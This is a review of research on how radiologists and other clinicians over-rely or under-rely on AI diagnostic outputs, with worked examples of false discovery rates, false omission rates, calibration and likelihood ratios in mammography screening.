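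Experience may offer less protection when the AI misses something. Knowing what a looping vessel looks like helps a specialist reject a false mark, but it doesn't help with an aneurysm the specialist never looks at. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but many of their readers assumed that the vendor had tuned the software for high sensitivity and showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss. In the British eye-tracking experiment, even veteran screening readers were misled when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality.

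Students and professionals differed in a similar way in a study of radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers online. Each participant judged three examinations of an arm or hand from a pool of 21, first using the images alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

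When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the professionals' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, the two groups gained about the same amount, 13.0 and 14.7 percentage points. Students reported that the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for professionals, a statistically significant difference. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant, and many participants read the X-rays on their phones, so the study only weakly supports the idea that experience protects reviewers from being misled by the AI.

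Reviewers' confidence may matter as well as their experience, depending on when they feel it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts and found that those with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided answers, relied less on the AI. Higher confidence while using the AI was associated with more reliance, perhaps because people feel surer of both their own opinion and a second one when the two agree.

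### A run of correct outputs

To build trust, Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct AI suggestions, and Kim and colleagues first showed their readers five sample cases that the tool had got right. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, so it is unclear how much of the over-reliance came from it. The idea that a reliable system makes people less watchful comes mainly from older research on automation.

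It is plausible in a clinic, where runs of correct outputs are much longer. In the Johns Hopkins figures, a threshold of 43 gives more than 900 correct clean outputs for every missed cancer. A radiologist could go months without encountering a miss, and might then fail to recognise one.

Trust can also fall quickly. Rainey and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 5. Over three examinations, the average fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among professionals. Nobody told them the correct diagnoses, so they presumably judged the AI by what they could see, such as a heatmap that highlighted an irrelevant part of the bone.

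In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) review 140 studies and describe clinicians losing trust after an error even when the system was performing as well as expected. The evidence for this is thin, because the review cites only two studies, a simulation of intensive care and the radiography experiment. In the radiography experiment, the AI was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, so participants had good reason to trust it less.

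Reviewers who lose trust in the AI may ignore or reject it when it is right, which is called under-reliance. Strong and colleagues found examples of clinicians dismissing alerts and being reluctant to use a system at all. In the radiography experiment, participants still ended up with the wrong answer about 37% of the time when the AI gave the right diagnosis.

The same reviewer can probably both over-rely and under-rely on a tool. Reviewers see false alarms much more often than they learn of misses, so a tool with many false alarms could lead them to dismiss its flags without making them any more suspicious when it flags nothing.

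Asking reviewers how much they trust a tool would not reveal this. Of the 140 studies in the review, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied at least partly on self-reports. Only six checked whether people's trust matched how often the AI was right.

### Time pressure and workload

Rosbach and colleagues directly tested how time pressure affects experts' use of AI advice. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 small images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, when they could see an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images had a time limit.

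A common way to measure how far such advice moves someone is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its answer.

Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate. They gave it more weight when time was short, but always slightly less than their own. The researchers call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to one piece of information. But averaging two independent estimates is sensible when they are about equally good, so a weight near 0.5 on the AI's estimate is not an error in itself. The experts'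 estimates were more accurate overall with AI, which also made up for some of the accuracy they lost when rushed.

The researchers found that experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after seeing bad AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not raise that rate, but it made the resulting estimates further from the truth.

Results from other fields on time pressure are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. Participants in their own study did one task at a time in a web browser. Claims about the effects of a long worklist, interruptions or the end of a shift are therefore still mostly inferences from research outside medicine.

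### When disease is rare

People miss a target more often when it is rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same pattern in a working hospital (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session.

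The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), but that difference could be due to chance. The radiologists probably missed more cancers in the clinic because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they call something suspicious.

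The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and everyone there knew they were in a study. But radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, which is the opposite of what we would expect if knowing that real patients depended on the result made them more careful.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), the Swedish reading experiment in the previous section, offers a similar comparison. The radiologists who originally screened the women found 61% of the cancers. The study radiologists, who read a list in which half the cases were cancers, found 81% of them without AI, even though the original radiologists had more information, including any symptoms the women had reported. But the two groups were different people, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

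None of these studies varied prevalence and AI advice together, so applying the result to AI review is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one because a radiologist doing ordinary screening already expects to find nothing, and an AI output that flags nothing gives them another reason to stop looking.

Sorting patients by risk could strengthen the effect. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues warn that when an AI sends the likely cancers to a separate list, radiologists may change their standards without noticing. They would be quicker to suspect cancer in patients on that list. The remaining list would contain even fewer cancers than usual, and if prevalence works as it did in the other studies, radiologists would become more likely to miss those cancers.

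### What the experiments leave out

Critics argue that these experiments exaggerate the danger. Sánchez points out that Dratsch and colleagues tested an invented system that was wrong far more often than tools in clinical use, on readings that had no consequences for patients. Kim and colleagues tested only nine readers, and half of the scans contained a false mark. Most of the experiments also used far more diseased cases than a reviewer would normally see.

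These are good reasons not to treat the results as estimates of how much harm AI does in a hospital. But some of the same features could make the experiments understate how easily a single AI error misleads a radiologist in an ordinary clinic. A list full of cancers keeps readers alert, which should reduce misses, and a tool that is often wrong gives them more chances to become suspicious of it.

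The best evidence on the overall effect comes from MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results, from about 106,000 women. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The trial also counted cancers that screening had not found and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. If clean outputs had led radiologists to miss many more cancers overall, the rate should have been higher in the AI group.

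A large American study supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes results published in July 2026 from 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. With AI, the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about the same as the specialists' rate with AI. The general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.4%, which is roughly ten more false alarms for each additional cancer detected. The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly.

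The general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and the specialists had 11, so years in the job are a poor guide to who will benefit from AI. Practice with the kind of image being read may matter more.

This study was not a randomised trial. According to *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, an abstract on the same programme, the researchers compared examinations from September 2021 to May 2022 with others from August to December 2022, after the programme introduced the AI. They had no data on missed cancers. A breast specialist also rechecked examinations that the AI had found suspicious but the first radiologist had cleared, so some of the improvement may have come from the specialist. This second check cannot catch cancers that the AI misses, because those examinations never reach the specialist.

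### How AI can help overall and still cause misses

The trial and the experiments can both be right. Suppose, for example, that 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, and the AI flags 85 of the cancers and misses 15.

| | Found among the 85 that the AI flags | Found among the 15 that the AI misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 65 | 9 | 74 |
| Radiologists with AI | 76 | 5 | 81 |

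The totals are close to the percentages in the Swedish trial. With AI, radiologists find 11 cancers they would have missed on their own but miss four they would have found, so the programme finds seven more overall. A trial that reported only the totals would show this benefit but not the four additional misses.

Now suppose a researcher picks 100 cancers for an experiment so that the AI misses half of them. If the radiologists respond to each kind of case as before, they will find about 68 cancers without AI and 61 with it. The same tool now appears to make the same radiologists less accurate, purely because of the cases the researcher chose.

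With these numbers, the AI stops helping overall once it misses about a third of the cancers. In the British eye-tracking experiment, the tool missed 35% because of the cases the researchers chose. A hospital could end up with a similar miss rate by accident if its tool performed much worse on local patients than it had in a trial, even if its radiologists read as carefully as those in the trial.

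## Working out the chance that a particular output is wrong

A reviewer can't tell whether a particular AI output is wrong, but can find out how often outputs of that kind are wrong. This rate is called the false discovery rate (FDR) for flagged outputs and the false omission rate (FOR) for clean ones. Both change with prevalence, the share of all reviewed cases that have the disease, so sensitivity and specificity alone aren't enough to calculate them.

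### The same tool at two prevalences

Suppose a hypothetical tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity assesses 10,000 patients, 1% of whom are ill. It flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and misses 10. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy patients, so 990 of its 1,080 flags, or about 92%, are wrong. If 20% of the patients were ill instead, it would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 ill patients and 800 of the 8,000 healthy ones, and about 31% of its flags would be wrong.

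| | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 990 of 9,900 | 800 of 8,000 |
| Flagged outputs that are wrong (FDR) | 990 of 1,080 (92%) | 800 of 2,600 (31%) |
| Clean outputs that are wrong (FOR) | 10 of 8,920 (0.11%) | 200 of 7,400 (2.7%) |

Both columns describe the same tool. The first could be a screening programme and the second a clinic for patients with symptoms. A doctor who works in both should expect most flags to be wrong in the screening programme and most to be right in the clinic. A clean output is about 24 times as likely to be wrong in the clinic, so the doctor should trust it much less there.

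The same calculation works for any tool:

FDR = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) + sensitivity × prevalence]

FOR = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

Each formula divides the wrong outputs of one kind, positive or negative, by all outputs of that kind. At 1% prevalence, the FDR is 0.099 ÷ (0.099 + 0.009), or 92%.

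Germany's public health institute used a Covid-19 rapid test to show that the chance of a positive result being wrong depends on how common the disease is (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026, *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*). The test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. When five people in 10,000 had the virus, 98% of positive results were false, compared with about 18% when 1,000 in 10,000 had it.

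### Why a low false omission rate can mislead

The invented tool has missed one in ten of the ill patients, even though its FOR of 0.11% sounds safe. The rate is low because those 10 patients are counted together with 8,910 healthy ones. At this prevalence, a worthless tool that never flagged anybody would have an FOR of only 1%, so its maker could truthfully advertise that 99% of its clean outputs were correct.

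The prevalence is therefore the baseline for judging an FOR. The chance of disease falls from 1% to 0.11% after a clean output from the invented tool, but stays at 1% after one from the worthless tool. Even with an FOR of 0.11%, a reviewer who sees 50 clean outputs a day, 250 days a year, will still see about 14 wrong ones a year.

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) scored 114,229 screening mammograms from San Francisco with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year. At a threshold of 0.20, the false omission rate (FOR) was 0.26%, but the negative outputs included 223 of the 864 cancers, or 26%.

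A high FDR can mislead in the opposite direction, by making reviewers think they can ignore flags. Although 92% of the invented tool's flags are wrong, a flag still raises the chance of disease from 1% to about 8%, and the flagged group includes 90 of the 100 ill patients.

A reviewer needs the false discovery rate, the false omission rate and the share of ill patients the tool misses, along with the prevalence and threshold they are based on. Counts can convey most of this briefly. Of every 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease. The tool flags nine of them and misses one, and it also flags 99 healthy patients.

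### Adding the reviewer's own suspicion

FDR and FOR describe an average patient, but a reviewer has often seen something that makes this patient more or less likely to be ill. A likelihood ratio makes it possible to take that into account. It is the frequency of an output among ill patients divided by its frequency among healthy ones:

likelihood ratio of a flagged output = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

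likelihood ratio of a clean output = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11

The reviewer converts the suspicion to odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio and converts the result back to a probability. A suspicion of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. After a clean output the odds fall to 0.048, which is a probability of about 4.5%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients like this one, 30 are ill and 70 are healthy. The tool would give clean outputs to three of the ill and 63 of the healthy, so three of the 66 patients with clean outputs, or about 4.5%, would be ill. A flagged output would raise the suspicion to 79%.

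Whether 4.5% is low enough to stop investigating depends on how bad each error would be. In the decision model in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is odds of 1 to 50, or about 2%. Because 4.5% is above that cut-off, the reviewer should order more tests despite the clean output.

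### When the reviewer and the AI find the same cases hard

The drop to 4.5% is correct only if the AI's output is independent of whatever made the reviewer unsure, and often it isn't. The AI and the reviewer work from the same image, and a faint or tiny tumour is hard for both to detect.

Suppose the tool misses 10% of all ill patients but 30% of the ill patients whose cases leave the reviewer unsure. Among the 100 patients above, it would give clean outputs to nine of the ill and 63 of the healthy. The chance of disease after a clean output would be nine in 72, or 12.5%, nearly three times the earlier figure.

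In the San Francisco data, radiologists had missed 82 of the 223 cancers (37%) that Mirai scored at 0.20 or below, but only 66 of the 641 (10%) that it scored higher. The researchers ran the model on old mammograms, so its scores can't have influenced the radiologists.

The counts can also be used to test the likelihood ratio. Of every 100,000 mammograms that the radiologists had passed as normal, 142 were from women who had cancer. Across the whole dataset, a low Mirai score has a likelihood ratio of 0.34, so the formula predicts 49 cancers per 100,000 among the mammograms that Mirai also scored low. The actual rate was 103 per 100,000, about twice the prediction. Some of those cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, but the formula's prediction is still wrong, because a second normal reading provides no evidence about a tumour that no one could see.

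The Norwegian screening data show the same thing on a larger scale. When the AI called 70% of examinations negative, those examinations included only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but 34.5% of those diagnosed between screening rounds, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*.

Radiologists don't seem to allow for this overlap. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 of them assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

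In the model that best fitted these results, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that the first error alone would still leave radiologists better off with AI than without it, while the second can leave them worse off.

The finding that radiologists gave the AI too little weight may be compatible with the experiments on automation bias. Those experiments mostly covered cases where the AI was wrong, while this one averaged over all cases. Radiologists could undervalue a good tool in general and still be too reassured when it makes the same mistake they did. A limitation of this experiment is that "accurate" meant agreement with a panel of five chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

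### Printing error rates beside each score

Many tools give a score without showing how often it is wrong. In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) raise six objections to this practice. They compare it to telling a doctor that a patient weighs more than 80 kg and asking whether to prescribe weight-loss drugs.

Companies use different scales, so a radiologist may use one mammography tool that scores from 1 to 10 and another that uses percentages. A tool's scale can also change after an update, so that a scan that scored 3 last year would score 2 this year. Radiologists disagree about which score justifies a biopsy, and each radiologist's interpretation of a score changes with experience. They also don't know how scores are distributed among their own patients, so they can't tell whether a 3 is unusual. Many tools use red and green in their displays, but about 8%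 of men of European descent have trouble telling these colours apart, and their meanings vary between cultures.

They propose that each hospital run the AI on its own past cases, where the outcome is known. For every possible score, the hospital calculates what the FDR and FOR would be if that score were the threshold, and the screen shows both figures beside the score. In their example, a mammogram scores 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The radiologist would learn that 98% of mammograms scoring 0.2 or more are false alarms, and that 0.24% of those scoring less are misses.

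A companion paper by Chung, Bernstein and colleagues (2025), *A universal translator for AI scores*, estimates these figures for an open-source breast cancer model from 130,712 mammograms, 907 of them with cancer. At the lowest thresholds, the FDR was 99.27% and the FOR was 0.03%. At the highest, they were 60.98% and 0.65%, so most of the mammograms flagged even at these thresholds were false positives. The FOR of 0.65% is low but not reassuring, because only 0.69% of all the mammograms were from women with cancer. The figures imply that at this threshold the model missed more than nine in ten cancers.

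A weakness of the proposal for anyone reading a single case is that an FDR "at 0.2" covers everyone who scored 0.2 or more, including patients with very high scores. In the San Francisco data, 2.2% of mammograms scoring above 0.20 were from women with cancer, but for scores between 0.15 and 0.25 the figure was 0.64% (93 of 14,543), slightly below the 0.76% average for all women. A score of 0.2 therefore means roughly ordinary risk, which neither the FDR nor the FOR shows clearly. A hospital could also print the cancer rate among patients with similar scores.

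Bernstein and colleagues expect the printed rates to make radiologists more consistent and, above all, to reduce false alarms. They describe a test in which radiologists would read the same images twice, about a month apart, once with scores alone and once with the error rates added. No one seems to have published such a test, and the group's 2026 paper is a simulation without readers. Researchers have told mock jurors an AI's FDR or FOR, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes. Bernstein discusses this research in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), but a juror's verdict on a radiologist is not evidence about how radiologists read. It is still possible that a radiologist would take an FOR of 0.24% as a reason to stop looking.

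### A commercial tool at two thresholds

Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared Transpara, the tool in the Johns Hopkins study, with radiologists who had read the same mammograms without it. ITN's *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) reports that the examinations took place from 2010 to 2019 and that a state cancer registry supplied the diagnoses made within a year. Most of the figures below, which cover 26,693 digital mammograms, come from AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*. The FDRs are calculated from the recall rates and, for the AI, the numbers of false alarms in Hall's *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2025).

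| | Radiologists | AI, flagging elevated scores only | AI, flagging intermediate scores too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms flagged | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Cancers missed | 11.4% | 25.6% | 6.0% |
| FDR | about 92% | about 97% | about 98.5% |
| FOR | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The FOR barely changes across the table, while the share of cancers missed ranges from 6% to more than 25%. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would think the three were equally safe. The FDR row also gives context for the AI's false alarms, since about 92% of the women the radiologists recalled did not have cancer either.

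Lowering the threshold to include intermediate scores added 7,365 false alarms to the existing 3,625. More than 99% of intermediate scores were false alarms. Chen and colleagues worried that automation bias could lead radiologists to recall many of these women unnecessarily. Because the cancers that the AI missed tended to be small, Chen and colleagues concluded that radiologists could probably trust a low-risk result when women are screened every year. That argument is weaker in Britain, where women wait three years between screens.

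The Johns Hopkins counts are similar. At the lower threshold, 98% of flags and 0.11% of clean outputs were wrong, and 13 of 164 cancers were missed.

### Base-rate neglect and natural frequencies

Printing error rates matters more because most clinicians can't work them out themselves. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) gave 414 doctors in Istanbul the prevalence of an invented disease and the accuracy of a test for it. When asked how likely the disease was after a positive result, the typical doctor said 95%, but the right answer was 2%.

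This is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common a condition is. A related mistake is to take a test's sensitivity for the chance that a positive result is right. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites research in which clinicians often made this mistake and got the right answer only about 10% of the time when the information was given as percentages. Base-rate neglect also occurs outside screening and family medicine. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found varying degrees of it among surgeons and gives the example of a suspected wrist fracture with a prior probability of 5%. A positive CT scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity raises that probability to only about 15%.

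The Istanbul doctors overestimated risk after negative results too. They typically put the chance of breast cancer at 10% for a woman with a normal mammogram, when the chance based on the evidence was near zero. Clean outputs could still reassure doctors too much, because a doctor can overestimate a risk in an interview and still cut a search short at the workstation, which is what the reading experiments measured.

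Medical training doesn't reliably help. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, often while feeling sure of their answer. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, although specialists and senior doctors did better than residents.

The best-known aid replaces percentages with counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies. According to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that this makes such problems easier. The paper applies the method to a mammogram with 90% sensitivity and a 9% false-positive rate. "1% prevalence" becomes "of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer". Nine of those 10 test positive, and so do about 89 of the other 990. Readers can then see without a formula that about 98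 women test positive and nine of them have cancer, so the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is about 9%.

More people work out the chance correctly when the information is given as counts (natural frequencies), but most still get it wrong. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, cite a meta-analysis in which 76% of people given counts failed. In their own trial, 329 medical and psychology students worked out the chance of infection after a positive test. With natural frequencies, 36.2% were right, compared with 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios.

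The order reversed when the students had to combine two positive tests. Only 4.9% succeeded with natural frequencies and 10.6% with likelihood ratios. A reviewer who has formed a suspicion and then sees an AI output faces much the same task, but a harder one because the two pieces of evidence overlap. Since about nine in ten students failed even with the better format, a hospital would do well to do the calculation itself and show reviewers the result. A graph may be better still. Ataç and colleagues mention a study in which 8% of clinicians' estimates were correct with sensitivity and specificity, 34% with likelihood ratios and 73% with a graph.

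People who know the base rates can also lose track of them while working with an AI. Von Felten and colleagues told 46 lay participants that in Europe the common cold was very common, influenza common and dengue fever very rare. Each participant then diagnosed 60 fictitious patients with the help of one AI and 60 with another. The researchers had trained one AI on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue, so the second suggested dengue far too often. Each AI was right on exactly half the cases shown.

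At first, participants chose dengue less often than the common cold, as they should have. Advice from the balanced AI made them choose dengue even less often, while advice from the skewed AI made them choose it more often. As the session with the skewed AI went on, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the AI's advice.

Yet the participants did not trust the skewed AI much. When they were wrong and it was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. They seem to have noticed a problem and discounted the advice, but still come to think that dengue was common. The participants were not clinicians, and no hospital would use a tool that was wrong half the time. But a tool with a high FDR also reports a rare disease far more often than it occurs, and nobody appears to have tested whether months of such flags change how common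 clinicians think the disease is.

### Why the figures have to be local

A hospital could calculate an FDR and FOR from the vendor's sensitivity and specificity and its own prevalence. Bernstein and colleagues advise against this where local data exist, because sensitivity and specificity can also differ between populations.

A British trial run of Google's mammography AI shows how far off the result can be. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested the system on 115,973 mammograms from 2015 and 2016, and it flagged 6.5% of them. In 2023, they ran it at two London screening services without letting it affect anyone's care. Within about two weeks, it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had to change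 the thresholds, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10.0%.

The AI could still tell cancers from normal mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods. But its scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer separated the same groups. Scanners may partly explain the shift. In the older data, the system flagged 10.9% of mammograms from a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those from the previous model. A hospital's FDR could therefore change after it bought new scanners, even without an update to the AI.

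Local figures also depend on how long the hospital waits for cancers to appear. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at the original screen, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. When they followed women for 39 months and included cancers found later, it was 54.1%. Two hospitals with the same tool and similar patients could correctly report very different miss rates, so hospitals should state the follow-up period with their figures. A hospital that never follows up patients the tool did not flag will record few misses and calculate an FOR that is too low.

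Even a correct local figure is an average over different kinds of patient. Among patients with a strong family history, prevalence might be 5% instead of 1%. If the invented tool works equally well for them, its FDR falls from 92% to 68% and its FOR rises from 0.11% to 0.58%. A reviewer who applied the hospital-wide figures to these patients would be too quick to dismiss flags and to accept clean outputs.

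The tool may also work better for some groups than for others. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences in accuracy by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. The AI's scores were somewhat high for Asian women and for women in their fifties, but mainly at thresholds outside the range the researchers used. They could not rule out that the AI found noticeably fewer cancers than the first human reader among women of mixed ethnicity and women in one deprivation group, because so few women in those groups had cancer.

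That shortage of cancers limits every local estimate, and it affects the FOR most. The London services could spot the surge in flags within two weeks, but the whole run of 9,266 women included only 73 cancers found at screening. A hospital would therefore need far more cases, and years of follow-up, to learn how often its unflagged outputs were wrong.

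## What reviewers do with scores, explanations and withheld outputs

Error rates describe groups of patients, but a reviewer needs to know whether to doubt a particular output. Developers have tried adding a confidence score, explaining the output, or withholding outputs that are likely to be wrong. Scores carry some information about errors, but people need practice and feedback to use it well. Explanations have mostly failed to stop clinicians from following wrong outputs. In the main experiment on withholding, hiding wrong outputs prevented the extra false alarms they caused but not the extra misses.

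### Calibration

A score is calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right. If a calibrated tool gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of pneumonia, about 70 of them have it. A tool is overconfident if only 50 do, and underconfident if 90 do.

A badly calibrated score can cause a reviewer to make either kind of error. Suppose a doctor orders more tests whenever the chance of cancer is above 2%. If the tool gives a group of patients a 1% chance when the true figure is 4%, the doctor will stop too early and miss cancers. If the tool gives 4% when the true figure is 1%, the doctor will order tests for patients who don't need them.

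A tool can be well calibrated without being accurate. In a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer, a tool that gave every woman a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which of them had it. A tool can also rank patients well but give them the wrong probabilities.

Moving a tool to a new hospital can cause this. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two AI models on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one model still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above those without it fairly well (AUC 0.83). But at the threshold chosen for the original hospital, where it had flagged 42% of cases, it flagged only one of Stanford's 121.

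A change in prevalence spoils a tool's calibration even if the tool distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones as well as before. If a tool is calibrated in a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, and a screening programme with 1% prevalence adopts it unchanged, only about 9% of the patients it scores at 70% will be ill.

Even an imperfect score can help a reviewer decide which outputs to doubt. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence as the distance between the score and the threshold, which was the best predictor of which flags were wrong in nearly every comparison. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and hospital. For one model in Hanoi, that share fell from 57% to 42%, so a reviewer would still have had to reject about two in five of the confident flags.

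### Learning to correct a misleading score

People can learn to allow for a badly calibrated score if they find out quickly when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, recruited 200 people online for a task with 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

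The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. In the overconfident group, the best strategy was to believe the AI only when its confidence was above about 75%. In the reversed group, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
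| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants corrected for scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard scores. Reversed scores were harder, and 44% of the participants who received them were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the participant's belief that it is right, v:

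log[v ÷ (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c ÷ (1 − c)]

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. At a stated confidence of 50%, the second term is zero, so belief depends only on b. At the start, participants treated a stated 50% as about a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, those with the overconfident AI treated it as about 13%, and those with the underconfident AI as about 92%.

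Clinical reviewers would find this much harder. The participants learned the correct answer after every round and saw about 25 wrong answers in a session of about nine minutes. Radiologists hear about false alarms much sooner than missed cancers, so they could become good at interpreting scores on flagged outputs while learning almost nothing about scores on unflagged ones. A software update could also change the scores after reviewers had learned to correct for them.

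### Probabilities and written explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, April 2026) compared probabilities with explanations written by a language model, and the better choice depended on the task. In the first task, 100 science and engineering students tried ten visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with a missing panel to work out. One group of 20 worked alone, and the other four groups saw answers from an AI that was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. One of these four groups saw only the answer, while the others also saw a probability for each option, a written explanation or a heat map.

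The researchers then gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six and wrong on four. They counted a "recovery" when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: accepted right answers | Puzzles: recovered from wrong answers | LSAT: accepted right answers | LSAT: recovered from wrong answers |
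|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the puzzles, probabilities had the highest recovery rate (30 out of 80) and written explanations the lowest (13 out of 80), but the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly between the four groups with AI. The only clear result was that all four did much better than students working alone, who solved 24.6% of the puzzles.

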